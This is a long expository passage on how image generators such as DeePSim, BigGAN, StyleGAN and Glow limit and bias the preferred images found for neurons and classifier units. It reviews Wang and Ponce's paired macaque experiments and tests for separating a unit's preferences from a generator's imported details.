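Abdal and colleagues also erased the eyes, nose or mouth from a face and reconstructed what was left. StyleGAN reproduced the gaps instead of filling them in, and the error rose from 0.20 to at most 0.31. StyleGAN can evidently draw an incomplete face when each layer gets a separate list of numbers and the search targets one.

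### Face generators with shorter codes

Generators with shorter codes do much worse, sometimes even on faces. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, trained two GANs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, mostly of young, light-skinned people without beards or glasses. One was DCGAN, an early design with a code of 100 numbers, and the other was a Progressive GAN with a code of 512. They gave the search only a limited number of measurements of the target image, each a random weighted sum of its pixels. Missing information causes part of the error when there are few measurements, so the error should keep falling as measurements are added if the generator can draw the target.

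For both GANs, the error soon levelled off, even on CelebA faces that weren't used in training. On faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the Progressive GAN failed to reproduce features that are uncommon in CelebA, such as darker skin and accessories. DCGAN removed the glasses and beard from a picture of a man. Some of the remaining error may come from searches that got stuck, but that wouldn't explain why the missing features were the ones that are rare in the training photographs.

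Daniels, Hand and Heckel (2020), in *Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder*, used a generator trained on CelebA faces, with a code of only 64 numbers, to help reconstruct photographs of birds. They added its output to that of a second, untrained network, whose weights they fitted to each picture separately, and optimized how much each output contributed. For birds, the face generator's share shrank, and the combination was only marginally better than the untrained network alone. They attribute this small advantage to general statistics that faces share with other images.

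A short code restricts the range whatever the training photographs show. Asim and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the generator is linear and pictures vary independently along a number of directions. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the average squared variation along direction $i$, from the largest to the smallest. Even the best generator with $k$ numbers in its code then has an average squared error of

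$$\sum_{i > k} \sigma_i^2 .$$

A generator can have a low average error and still be unable to draw what a particular unit prefers. Suppose images vary along four directions, with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. A generator with two input numbers covers the first two directions and leaves an error of 1.25 out of a total of 21.25, or about 6%. But it can't draw any variation along the third direction, so it can't show what a unit that responds only to that direction prefers.

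### A generator that can draw every image

Asim and colleagues compared the GANs with Glow, a generator whose design guarantees that every image has a code. A step of Glow splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $v$. It leaves $u$ unchanged and replaces $v$ with

$$v' = s(u)\,v + t(u),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are values that a learned network computes from $u$. Since $u$ is still there afterwards, one can recompute $s(u)$ and $t(u)$ and recover $v = (v' - t(u))/s(u)$. Glow stacks many of these steps and mixes the numbers between them, and every step can be undone. To find the code of an image, one runs the network backwards. The code has to be as long as the image, which means 12,288 numbers for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

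For such a generator, the inequality between searching over codes and searching over all images becomes an equality:

$$\max_{z} f(G(z)) = \max_{x} f(x).$$

In principle, then, a search over Glow's codes can reach any image the unit prefers, including the noise patterns that pixel searches tend to return. Asim and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own setting, where the generator's range contains every unwanted image as well as the wanted ones.

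Glow is still biased toward some images, because it is trained so that the codes of its training photographs follow a bell curve around zero. Pictures unlike those photographs tend to have larger codes, which are less probable under Glow. A search that starts at zero or penalizes large codes therefore finds face-like images more easily. A researcher who wants to avoid noise has to add some such restriction, and the training photographs then influence the search results again.

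The preference also causes practical difficulties. In an appendix, Asim and colleagues report tests of the CelebA-trained Glow on a car, a house door and butterfly wings. Glow assigned these pictures a higher probability than noise but a much lower one than faces, and its output could grow without limit at codes this far from the ones used in training. Given about one measurement for every five pixel values, Glow still rebuilt the pictures better than Lasso, a standard method that involves no training. When Glow had to fill in a missing part of a picture, the results got worse the less the picture resembled a face. A search for a unit's preferred image may be more like filling in a missing part, because the unit's response doesn't determine everything in the picture.

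### Photographs that ImageNet generators can't rebuild

Wang and Ponce tested how well the two ImageNet generators that researchers have used most with neurons could reconstruct random photographs. DeePSim did so much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce something object-like whatever the target was. At least some of the photographs appear to have come from ImageNet, so BigGAN struggled with the kind of picture it was trained on. BigGAN's shorter code may be part of the reason. Wang and Ponce didn't separate errors caused by BigGAN's limited range from errors caused by the search.

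The FID scores, where lower means closer to ImageNet photographs, seem to point the other way:

| Images | FID to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, with the codes of ImageNet's classes | 10 |
| THINGS (photographs of objects) | 22 |
| COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) | 44 |
| BigGAN, with random class codes | 44 |
| DeePSim | 197 |
| Pink noise | 380 |
| White noise | 416 |

DeePSim can reconstruct photographs better than BigGAN even though its FID is far worse (higher). FID measures the images a generator produces from typical codes, whereas a reconstruction test measures how closely the generator can match a photograph using any code. Photographs may occupy a small part of DeePSim's range that random codes rarely reach. FID therefore doesn't show how wide a range of images a generator can produce.

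The score of 10 also overstates how close BigGAN's images are to ImageNet during a search. Wang and Ponce measured it using the codes of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a search can move freely between classes. With random class codes, BigGAN's FID is 44, the same as for the real photographs in COCO. These images are less like ImageNet's, but FID can't show whether they are less realistic.

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose and colleagues claim that DeePSim is more expressive than ordinary GANs because it can use codes outside its training, but they cite earlier work for this rather than testing it. Wang and Ponce's result supports the claim that DeePSim is more expressive, but not this explanation, because DeePSim can rebuild a photograph using a code close to one from its training. The scrambled and recoloured images that Nguyen and colleagues got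 from DeePSim are better evidence for the explanation, as are the renderings and the synthetic texture that Xiao and Kreiman reproduced. StyleGAN's cars suggest that such codes aren't unique to DeePSim, since StyleGAN's normal training doesn't include sets of 18 unrelated lists either.

### Objects missing from the generated scenes

A generator can also fail to draw things that are in its training photographs. Bau and colleagues studied GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They ran 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs through a network that labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared how much area each kind filled in the two sets. The Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The one trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture.

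To check that the labelling network hadn't just failed to recognize badly drawn people, Bau and colleagues reconstructed individual photographs that contained the missing objects. In most of their examples, the objects were absent from the reconstruction rather than distorted, as if a large figure in front of a church had never been there.

Since searches over the full generator got stuck, Bau and colleagues searched over the input to its later layers, $G_f$. These layers can draw everything that the whole generator can, and usually more:

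$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f).$$

If the later layers can't draw a person, neither can the whole generator. That argument is sound, but showing that the later layers can't draw a person takes a search that would have found one if they could. The search reconstructed 100 of the generator's own images almost perfectly, which is reassuring. However, Bau and colleagues penalized inputs that differed much from those the early layers normally supply, so they didn't explore everything the later layers can draw. Their examples show that people are at least hard to get from this generator, which may be all that matters for a search guided by a unit.

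How much a generator leaves out depends on its design. Bau and colleagues summarized the differences in object frequencies in a single score, on which lower is better. Three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs scored 428 (WGAN-GP, an earlier design), 85 (Progressive GAN) and 23 (StyleGAN). Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. The problem extends beyond scenes with unusual objects. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports reconstruction tests on 50,000 training images, most of which an ordinary GAN failed to rebuild well.

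### Why realism and breadth pull against each other

GAN training punishes bad pictures more than missing ones. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes one common account of this, according to which GAN training approximately minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p) = \sum_x p_G(x) \ln \frac{p_G(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p_G(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$ and $p(x)$ is its probability among the training photographs.

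Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show crowds. A generator that draws only perfect dogs has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Another generator draws both subjects equally often, but 10% of its images look like nothing in the collection. Its divergence is infinite, because $p(x)$ is zero for those images. By this measure, leaving out half the collection is much better than producing a few strange pictures.

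Exchanging $p$ and $p_G$ reverses the ranking. The divergence is now infinite for the generator that draws only dogs and $\ln(0.5/0.45)$, or about 0.11, for the one with the strange pictures. The reconstruction terms in DeePSim's training have a similar effect, because the generator can't minimize them without drawing crowds.

The truncation trick further narrows the range of images a realistic generator produces. *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (2023) measures how well generated images match all of ImageNet, on a scale where 1 is perfect. BigGAN-deep scored 1.74 at a truncation setting of 1.0, 1.96 at 0.8 and 2.32 at 0.6. A researcher who chooses the setting by how the images look will therefore probably choose one that covers less of ImageNet.

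A better network can improve both realism and breadth. StyleGAN's bedrooms were closer to the photographs than those of older designs and had fewer objects missing. But as Daniels and colleagues point out, a GAN whose pictures look good may still be unable to represent a particular image, and people mostly judge GANs by how their pictures look. In feature visualization, a unit's preferred image may also be unrealistic, and a generator that draws only realistic images can't draw it.

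Diffusion models may avoid part of this trade-off. They usually start from noise with as many numbers as the image they work on, so they don't have BigGAN's short code. Guidance can also push them toward improbable images if the unit's response is strong enough. In these respects they are more like Glow than a GAN. Wang and Ponce recommend extending their comparison to diffusion models, which they expect to bring opportunities and difficulties for experiments on neurons.

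How much a missing feature reveals about a unit depends on the generator. If a face-trained StyleGAN draws no wheels, or BigGAN always draws an object, this is hardly evidence about the unit, because these generators would probably do the same for many other units. If a DeePSim image lacks something that DeePSim has been shown to draw, the absence is better evidence, provided the search went well. Glow's range can't explain an absence, but the search or a penalty on large codes still can.

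## What changes when two generators are used on the same unit

Reconstruction tests show what a generator can produce, but not how much a unit's preferred image changes when a researcher switches generators for the same unit. Wang and Ponce ran the most direct test of this on neurons in macaque visual cortex, using DeePSim, which produces texture-like images, and BigGAN, which produces object-centred ones.

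### Two searches on one neuron

Wang and Ponce implanted electrodes in three areas of the visual cortex. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges and simple patterns, V4 comes later in the same pathway, and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) comes later still and contributes to object recognition. Each day, the researchers chose one site, found the part of the visual field it responded to, and showed the images there. They ran two searches side by side, one with each generator. They mixed the two sets of images in random order, and each search used only the firing rates for its own images to propose its next batch.

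The mixing matters because an electrode's signal drifts over a session and the monkey's alertness varies. If the searches had run one after the other, these changes could have made one generator look better. Wang and Ponce also showed ten fixed images throughout each session to check that the recording stayed stable.

Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, which draws new codes from a cloud around the most successful earlier ones and gradually moves and reshapes the cloud. Only the size of the initial steps differed (3.0 for DeePSim and at most 0.4 for BigGAN), because the two code spaces have different scales. Wang and Ponce chose BigGAN's step size in tests on artificial units before the monkey experiments.

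They ran 170 sessions and discarded 16 that were unstable or had fewer than 15 batches. The remaining 154 sessions, 90 from monkey A and 64 from monkey B, covered 87 electrode locations. Some sites therefore appear more than once, so the sessions aren't fully independent. At most sites, the electrode picked up several neighbouring neurons at once.

### A brown surface and a bird

At one PIT site in monkey A, the DeePSim search started from shapeless textures and ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search started from something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature standing on grass. Both searches raised the firing rate, and the rates for the last two batches didn't differ significantly (p = 0.33).

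A researcher who had only the BigGAN image might well have concluded that the site responds to birds. Wang warns that a label such as "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap" (John, 2026, *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, an article from Wang's institute at Harvard). The site fired about as strongly to the DeePSim image, which contains no bird or grass. Wang and Ponce point out that the bird's neck has a curved edge much like the one in the brown surface, and they suggest that the site responds to this edge.

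The comparison shows that the site can fire at this rate without a bird. The rest of the bird may still contribute, because the brown surface may have other features that make up for the missing ones. One could test this by showing the bird without the grass, or the neck alone.

A PIT site in monkey B gave a similar result. The BigGAN image showed a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre. The DeePSim image was a jumble of colours, but it had a similar orange-red patch in the same place, and the site responded about equally to both.

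### Success in three areas

Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive batches rose significantly above the rate in the first two (p < 0.01). The number of successful searches depended strongly on the area:

| Area | Sessions | DeePSim successes | BigGAN successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

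The criterion is rather generous, because in a session with dozens of batches, two may look good by chance. But Wang and Ponce found the same pattern when they compared the first two batches with the last two.

The criterion also puts BigGAN at a disadvantage because its starting images produced higher firing rates than DeePSim's in all three areas, so its searches had less room to improve. This disadvantage can't explain the result in V1, though, since DeePSim's final images produced higher firing rates than BigGAN's there.

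BigGAN probably fails in V1 because it can't adjust edges one at a time, even though its pictures are full of them. To move an edge slightly or change its angle, the search may have to change the pose or shape of a whole animal, which moves many other edges too. John reports a comparison by Wang that fits this case, in which a patron commissions a painting from an artist who speaks a different language. The artist may be unable to paint what the patron has in mind, which corresponds to a limit of the generator's range, or the patron may be unable to explain it, which corresponds to a failure of the search.

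It is hard to tell from a low firing rate alone whether the generator can't produce a better image or the search failed to find one, as Wang and Ponce show with a simulation. They placed an invertible network between the codes and an artificial response function with a maximum of 1.0. Like Glow, such a network can reach every point, so the maximum stayed at 1.0. But as they made the network deeper, both gradient and evolutionary searches ended at lower values, because the response changed less smoothly with the code.

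In PIT, if a search with one generator succeeded at a site, a search with the other was much more likely to succeed there too, probably because some sites gave a stronger or cleaner signal. When both searches fail at a site, the cause may therefore be the recording rather than the generators.

### Final firing rates and their timing

To compare final firing rates across sites, Wang and Ponce divided each batch's average by the highest batch average that either search reached in that session. In sessions where both searches succeeded, V4 sites ended at 0.90 with DeePSim and 0.78 with BigGAN, while PIT sites ended at 0.821 and 0.820. The PIT standard errors are about 0.02 each, so the true averages could differ by a few hundredths but probably not by much more.

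These averages leave out sessions in which one generator failed. When Wang and Ponce included every session with at least one success, they again found no significant difference in PIT overall, although BigGAN had a slight advantage in monkey A. In more than 40% of PIT sessions, BigGAN's images evoked significantly higher firing rates throughout the search, so the choice of generator does matter at many sites, even though the averages are nearly the same.

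The BigGAN search was also faster in PIT, where it needed about 18 batches to reach 80% of its total improvement and the DeePSim search needed about 22. The DeePSim search needed only about 10 batches in V1 and 14 in V4. A short experiment with DeePSim would therefore stop far from its best image more often in PIT than in V1.

In PIT, the two generators' images also differed in when they produced firing, though their averages were nearly equal. DeePSim's images produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds on. Wang and Ponce's search maximized the average from 50 to 200 milliseconds, over which these differences roughly canceled out. Counting only the early spikes would have favored DeePSim and counting only the late ones BigGAN, and a search that used a different window would probably have led to different images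 too. In V4, DeePSim's images produced more firing from 50 to 110 milliseconds, after which the responses were similar.

An artificial unit in an ordinary classifier gives one number for each image, whereas a neuron may respond to one feature early and another later. Two images that produce the same average firing rate may therefore activate the neuron in different ways, which complicates the idea that a neuron has a single preferred image.

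### What the paired images have in common

Two examples with a matching edge or patch of colour could be coincidence, since people easily find resemblances when they look for them. Wang and Ponce therefore checked whether images from the same site resemble each other more than images from different sites.

Wang and Ponce first located the part of each image that mattered to the neuron. One layer of the AlexNet classifier represents an image as a 13 by 13 grid, with a list of features at each position. For each position, they used the features to predict the neuron's responses to all the images from a search. The positions where the predictions were best form a mask of the relevant area. The masks from the DeePSim and BigGAN searches had a median correlation of 0.13 at the same site and 0.004 at different sites.

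The same-site correlation is clearly higher, though still low, and it reflects location more than content. A neuron responds to only one part of the visual field, so its two masks should overlap somewhat even if one search produced a bird's neck there and the other produced a wheel.

A further test compared content, meaning which features predicted the response within the most important region. The median correlation was 0.034 between searches at the same site and 0.003 between searches at different sites. Wang and Ponce call the effect small to moderate. Their effect size of 0.208 means that a randomly chosen same-site correlation exceeds a randomly chosen different-site one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the site made no difference.

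They also compared whole images, using the features of a ResNet50 classifier that its developers had trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The average similarity was 0.414 for a DeePSim and a BigGAN image from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. The standard deviation among the different-site pairs was 0.078, so the difference is

$$\frac{0.414 - 0.397}{0.078} \approx 0.22$$

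standard deviations. If both sets of similarities roughly follow bell curves, a random same-site pair is more alike than a random different-site pair about 56% of the time. Someone who saw only the two pictures could hardly tell whether they came from the same neuron.

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the test compared 154 same-site pairs with all 23,562 (154 × 153) possible different-site pairs. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't, because each image appears in many of them. A better test would repeatedly pair the BigGAN images with the DeePSim images at random and count how often the average similarity reaches 0.414.

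The figure of 0.22 may be too low. Wang and Ponce included all 154 sessions, even those in which a search had failed and its final image revealed little about the neuron. If the two images share only a small patch, a measure of whole images will also mostly reflect the rest of the image. On the other hand, the different-site pairs mix areas and animals, so some of the difference could arise because PIT sites tend to produce one kind of image and V1 sites another, without any resemblance specific to the site.

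To reduce the influence of irrelevant surroundings, Wang and Ponce fitted a model to the images and responses from each search and made an image that maximized the model's prediction. They call these images feature exemplars. The table shows how similar they are according to three classifiers, with the difference expressed in units of the standard deviation of the different-site pairs.

| Classifier and layer | Same site | Different sites | Difference in standard deviations |
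|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 0.609 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 0.481 | 0.439 | 0.33 |
| VGG, layer 4 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.22 |
| VGG, layer 5 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.20 |
| ResNet50, layer 3 | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.21 |
| ResNet50, layer 4 | 0.539 | 0.521 | 0.25 |

The same-site pairs are more alike in every row, so the result doesn't depend on one classifier. But the differences are small, even after this attempt to isolate what matters. The six rows also aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same exemplars.

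Finally, Wang and Ponce looked for resemblance concentrated in one part of the images. They computed how similar the two images were at each position, averaged this over windows of different sizes, and recorded the highest values. The score was 0.0017 for same-site pairs and 0.0016 for different-site pairs. This difference was highly consistent across sites (p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸) but was only about 6%.

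### The same comparison on artificial units

Wang and Ponce ran parallel searches on units in ResNet50, in EfficientNet-B6 (a newer classifier), and in a version of each trained on deliberately misleading images. They took 50 units from each major layer and ran ten searches per unit with each generator. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer, though the gap shrank in deeper layers. In the brain, by contrast, the gap had disappeared by PIT.

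DeePSim outperformed BigGAN even in the last layer, whose units stand for ImageNet's classes, although BigGAN had been trained to draw each of those classes. Wang and Ponce attribute the result to a known tendency of ImageNet classifiers to rely on texture more than shape. DeePSim's wider range may also contribute, since it can reconstruct photographs that BigGAN can't.

BigGAN also scored lower when Wang and Ponce searched with gradients, so the evolutionary algorithm wasn't the reason for its lower scores. In 97,730 gradient searches on the two ResNet50 versions, using several algorithms and step sizes, the median activation was 5.22 for DeePSim and 1.115 for BigGAN. A unit's true maximum must be at least as high as the best score either generator reaches, so many of BigGAN's images fell far short of it, which a researcher using only BigGAN would have had no way of knowing.

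The contrast between PIT and the classifiers may partly depend on how long the searches ran. In the classifiers, DeePSim took longer to overtake BigGAN for deeper units. In PIT, BigGAN led for most of the search, and the two generators were about equal at the end. With more batches, DeePSim might have overtaken BigGAN there too. Wang and Ponce stopped each session when the firing rate levelled off, which makes this less likely, but a slow rise is hard to see in a noisy recording.

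Artificial units have no noise, so repeated searches can show how much the images vary when nothing changes except the randomness of the search. Wang and Ponce compared the final images in three ways:

- Images from the same unit and the same generator were the most alike, especially with DeePSim.
- Images from the same unit but different generators were less alike.
- Images from different units and different generators were the least alike.

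Swapping the generator changes a unit's image more than repeating the search does, but the two generators' images of the same unit are still more alike than images of different units. This held in all four networks, and the gap between same-unit and different-unit pairs was larger in deeper layers.

The value of 0.414 is hard to interpret because Wang and Ponce give no corresponding figure for repeated searches on neurons with one generator. Switching generators would have changed little if two DeePSim searches on the same neuron typically had a similarity of 0.43, but a great deal if they typically had a similarity of 0.8.

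### Shared features or unrelated preferences

Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for why one neuron responds strongly to such different images. The neuron may respond to a small local feature, such as a curved edge, that both generators can draw, though they surround it with different things. Or it may respond to several unrelated things, and each generator produces the one it draws best. Researchers have found units of the second kind in artificial networks and call this superposition or polysemanticity.

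Equal firing rates can't decide between these explanations. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions to the response add up. Let $s$ be the contribution of whatever the two images share, and let $u_D$ and $u_B$ be the contributions of everything else in the DeePSim and BigGAN images. The responses are

$$r_D = s + u_D, \qquad r_B = s + u_B.$$

If $r_D = r_B$, then $u_D = u_B$, but their size is still unknown. If both responses are 100 spikes per second, for example, the shared feature might contribute all 100, none, or any amount in between, with the rest of each image contributing the remainder.

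Wang and Ponce favour the explanation that the images share a local feature. Their comparisons support the claim that images from the same neuron have something in common, which would be unlikely if the two searches always found unrelated preferences. But a similarity score doesn't measure how much the shared part contributes to the response, because a small patch could account for the whole response and barely affect the score. Measuring $s$ would require showing the neuron the shared patch on a plain background, and then each image with the patch removed.

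The timing of the responses suggests that the answer varies between neurons. Across the 87 sessions where both searches succeeded, the less alike two images looked, the more the time courses of their responses tended to differ (a correlation of −0.29 between similarity and difference). The difference in average firing rate was not significantly related to how alike the images looked. When two images differ a lot, the neuron may therefore be responding to different things at different moments, and Wang and Ponce allow that superposition may occur in some time windows. But a correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so the time course alone is a poor guide to whether a given pair shares a feature.

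Most electrodes recorded several neurons, which also makes unrelated preferences more plausible. If one neuron at a site responds to curved edges and its neighbour to feathers, the combined signal could rise for either. Neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Xiao and Kreiman's blends of images had already suggested that artificial units can have separate peaks within a single generator's range. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) used a DeePSim generator to study 360 units from six layers of a ResNet50. She found an image that strongly activated a unit, then searched for images that produced a chosen level of activation but differed as much as possible from the first image. Some searches started from the first image and others from random codes.

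If all the images with a given activation formed one connected region, both kinds of search should have reached images about equally far away. In every layer, the searches from random codes reached more distant images, about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far away in two middle layers, with larger ratios in the deeper layers. Wang concludes that the units have several peaks, which are more isolated in deeper layers. But the same pattern could appear if the searches starting from the first image got stuck, because the argument assumes they can explore the whole connected region.

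Separate peaks can correspond to related things. Two images may be far apart because they show the same edge against different backgrounds. But the result shows that different images for the same unit aren't always due to the generators. A second search with the same generator may also end at another peak, so a researcher comparing generators should run each more than once.

Wang's thesis also describes a neuron whose response depended little on colour. The search led to a reddish-pink round object. Wang then measured the responses to related images and found a closed loop of images that all produced about 80% of the maximum firing rate. Along the loop, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went through all the hues. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. If one generator had produced a red ball for this neuron and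 another a green one, the two pictures would have looked contradictory, even though both fit a preference for round objects.

### Same training images, different designs

Since DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, the difference between the brown surface and the bird must come from the generators' architecture, their training objectives, their codes or the search. The experiment doesn't show which of these is responsible. Wang and Ponce suggest varying the layers or the training objective one at a time.

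Wang and Ponce argue against one explanation, that DeePSim is easier to steer. If it were, it should have had the advantage in every area, but its advantage disappeared in PIT. This rules out an advantage that is the same everywhere, but not one that depends on the area, and their own analysis of CaffeNet suggests that such effects exist. The activations of deeper units were closer to a weighted sum of BigGAN's code numbers, whereas DeePSim's codes showed no clear trend. BigGAN's codes may therefore be easier to optimize for units late in the pathway, whether or not its images suit those units better.

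The experiment has little to say about how the training photographs limit the result. If ImageNet lacks something that a neuron responds to, both generators may fail to draw it, and their agreement would hide the gap. They can also share an imported feature. Take the toy unit that responds $3a + 4b$ to curves and orange and ignores grass, and suppose that both generators learned from photographs in which orange always came with an equal amount of grass. One generator draws images of the form $(a, b, b)$, and the other can't draw curves and is limited to $(0, b, b)$. The searches return

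$$(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0.8) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,\ 1,\ 1).$$

Both images contain orange and grass, but only one contains a curve. Someone who trusted only the features they share would conclude that the unit responds to grass and would miss the curve.

Wang and Ponce advise researchers to use several generators in experiments on neurons, so that they don't overinterpret human expectations built into a generator or quirks of its architecture. In the example of the bird on grass, the second image casts doubt on the obvious interpretation. In a recording session, however, the second search takes half the time the monkey could have spent seeing images from the first. That seems justified when a researcher wants to say what a neuron responds to, and less so when the only aim is to make it fire. For the toy unit, a third generator trained on the same photographs might well add grass too. A generator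 trained on different photographs would be more useful, as would a direct test with and without the grass.

Isolating the effect of the training photographs would require training the same generator design on two collections and comparing the images each version returns for the same units. The collections could differ in a single respect, such as whether birds appear on grass or on bare ground. Each version would need several training runs from different random starting weights, because two generators trained on the same photographs may also return different images. If the images differed more between collections than between training runs on the same collection, the extra difference would be due to the photographs.

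A brief literature search found no experiment of this kind. The closest is Xiao and Kreiman's comparison of DeePSim generators trained on ImageNet and on Places, which covered activations but not what the images showed.

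## Whether object-like realism comes from the unit or the generator

When a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that a synthetic image can help answer this. If a search that starts from scratch also produces a lawn mower on grass, they write, "we can be more confident" that the unit has learned to pay attention to the grass.

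How much more confident depends on how often grass would appear anyway. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the unit responds to grass change as follows once the image turns out to contain some:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{grass in image} \mid \text{unit responds to grass})}{P(\text{grass in image} \mid \text{unit ignores grass})}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a unit is initially as likely to respond to grass as not. A search over pixels draws grass 90% of the time for a unit that responds to it and 10% of the time for one that doesn't. Grass is then 9 times as likely to appear if the unit responds to it, so finding it raises the probability that the unit does from 50% to 90%. Now suppose a generator has learned that lawn mowers stand on grass, and draws grass in 95% of its lawn mower images for a unit that doesn't respond to it and 99% for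 one that does. The ratio is now about 1.04, so finding grass raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. An image without grass would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 17%, because this generator rarely leaves out the grass by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues may still be right about the lawn mower unit. CaffeNet and their generator both learned from ImageNet, so if most of its mowers stand on grass, training would have encouraged the classifier to use grass as a clue and the generator to draw it. This makes the image hard to interpret, because the generator is most likely to add a detail when the unit may well have learned it too.

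### Preferred features, companions and filler

A detail can appear in a unit's image for three reasons. The unit may respond to it. It may be a companion, which the generator tends to produce together with something the unit responds to, such as grass with a mower. Or it may be filler, which the generator produces in most of its images regardless of the unit, such as a blurred background behind a centred object. Companions and filler are both imported features, but they need different tests.

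| Detail | Changes the unit's response | More common in the unit's images than in random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred feature | yes | yes |
| Companion | no | yes |
| Filler | no | no |

It can be hard to tell from an image whether a detail comes from the unit or the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for an image that activates CaffeNet's lobster and candle units together, they got people eating lobster from a plate, not a burning lobster. They suggest that this reveals a new aspect of what one of the units detects. But lobsters and candles also appear together at dinners, so the generator may have added the people and the plate because they are common in such scenes.

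Four checks can help determine whether an image's object-like realism comes from the unit or the generator. A researcher can compare the image with images generated from random codes, remove or isolate parts of it and measure the unit's response again, probe the unit without a learned generator, or run the same search on a unit whose preference is known.

### Comparing with random codes

Images made from random codes show what a generator produces when it isn't being optimized for any unit. If 80% of them have a blurred background, a blurred background in a unit's image gives almost no information about the unit. This check is easy to run because it needs no recordings, and it works well for identifying details that the generator adds regardless of the unit.

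Comparing a unit's images with random images identifies companions only if the researcher picks the right random images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that grass appears in 20% of random images and 90% of the images for a lawn mower unit. This difference suggests that the unit favours grass, but the mower explains all of it if 90% of the random images that contain a mower also contain grass. If only 60% of them do, the search has favoured grass more than the mower explains, although it may have favoured something that usually comes with grass, such as the colour green.

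With BigGAN, a researcher can collect random images of mowers by specifying that class. DeePSim has no classes, and its random codes mostly produce textures. A fairer baseline than random codes would be an otherwise normal search in which the firing rates are shuffled among the images. The algorithm then has no information about the neuron, so whatever keeps appearing must come from the generator or the algorithm. Images from the same search on other neurons are also a useful baseline, though they reflect those neurons' preferences too.

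### Removing and isolating parts

The most direct way to find out whether a detail matters is to take it away. Consider an invented example, modelled on the neural site for which Wang and Ponce got a bird on grass from BigGAN and a brown curved surface from DeePSim. Suppose the responses, in spikes per second, are:

| Image | Response |
|---|---|
| Bird on grass | 50 |
| Curved edge of the neck alone | 48 |
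| Bird on grass without that edge | 12 |
| Blank screen | 10 |

The edge raises the response by 38 above the blank screen's 10, and everything else in the picture adds 2, which gives the full picture's response, $10 + 38 + 2 = 50$. Most of the bird therefore makes hardly any difference, although someone who saw only the picture would have called this a bird neuron.

The neuron's response to the blank screen matters here. If it did not fire at all, the edge would contribute 48 spikes and the rest 12, which adds up to 60, not 50. The two contributions would then overlap, or the neuron would be near its maximum firing rate, and there would be no clean way to divide the 50 spikes between them.

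Both tests are necessary because either one alone can mislead. The table shows four possible results for a neuron that fires 50 spikes per second to the whole picture and 10 to a blank screen.

| Edge alone | Picture without the edge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | The edge accounts for nearly all of the response |
| 12 | 48 | The edge is an imported feature |
| 48 | 47 | The edge is enough, but so is something else |
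| 14 | 12 | The neuron needs the edge together with something else |

A researcher needs both tests, because isolating the edge doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, and removing it doesn't distinguish the first from the last. Even the first row doesn't prove that the neuron ignores grass, since the grass might add 5 spikes while some part of the bird takes away 3. Showing the same bird on bare ground would settle that.

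Removing a part also adds something to the picture. If the researcher paints over the neck, a neuron that responds to edges may respond to the edge of the paint. Filling the gap with another generator avoids that edge but introduces the generator's own biases. Swapping parts between pictures often adds fewer artifacts. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers interchanged the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in photorealistic images. Most neurons in two face-selective areas responded to individual features, and few were sensitive to particular combinations. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports a similar result for pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. Face cells responded mainly to individual parts, such as dark holes in a leather belt, and the parts didn't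 have to form a face.

However, the surroundings sometimes matter. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, researchers recorded from two face-selective areas while macaques looked at complex natural scenes. The neurons responded to faces, but also to places where a body suggested that a face ought to be, even if something else was there. If a generator draws a body under a face for such a neuron, the body may contribute to the response even though it looks incidental. A researcher who removed the body in advance, assuming that face neurons need only faces, would lose part of the neuron's preference.

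### Probing a unit without a learned generator

If a detail also appears without a trained generator, the generator can't be its only source. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, using an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They looked for units in its last convolutional layer that responded more strongly to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces, and found about 250 on average among 43,264.

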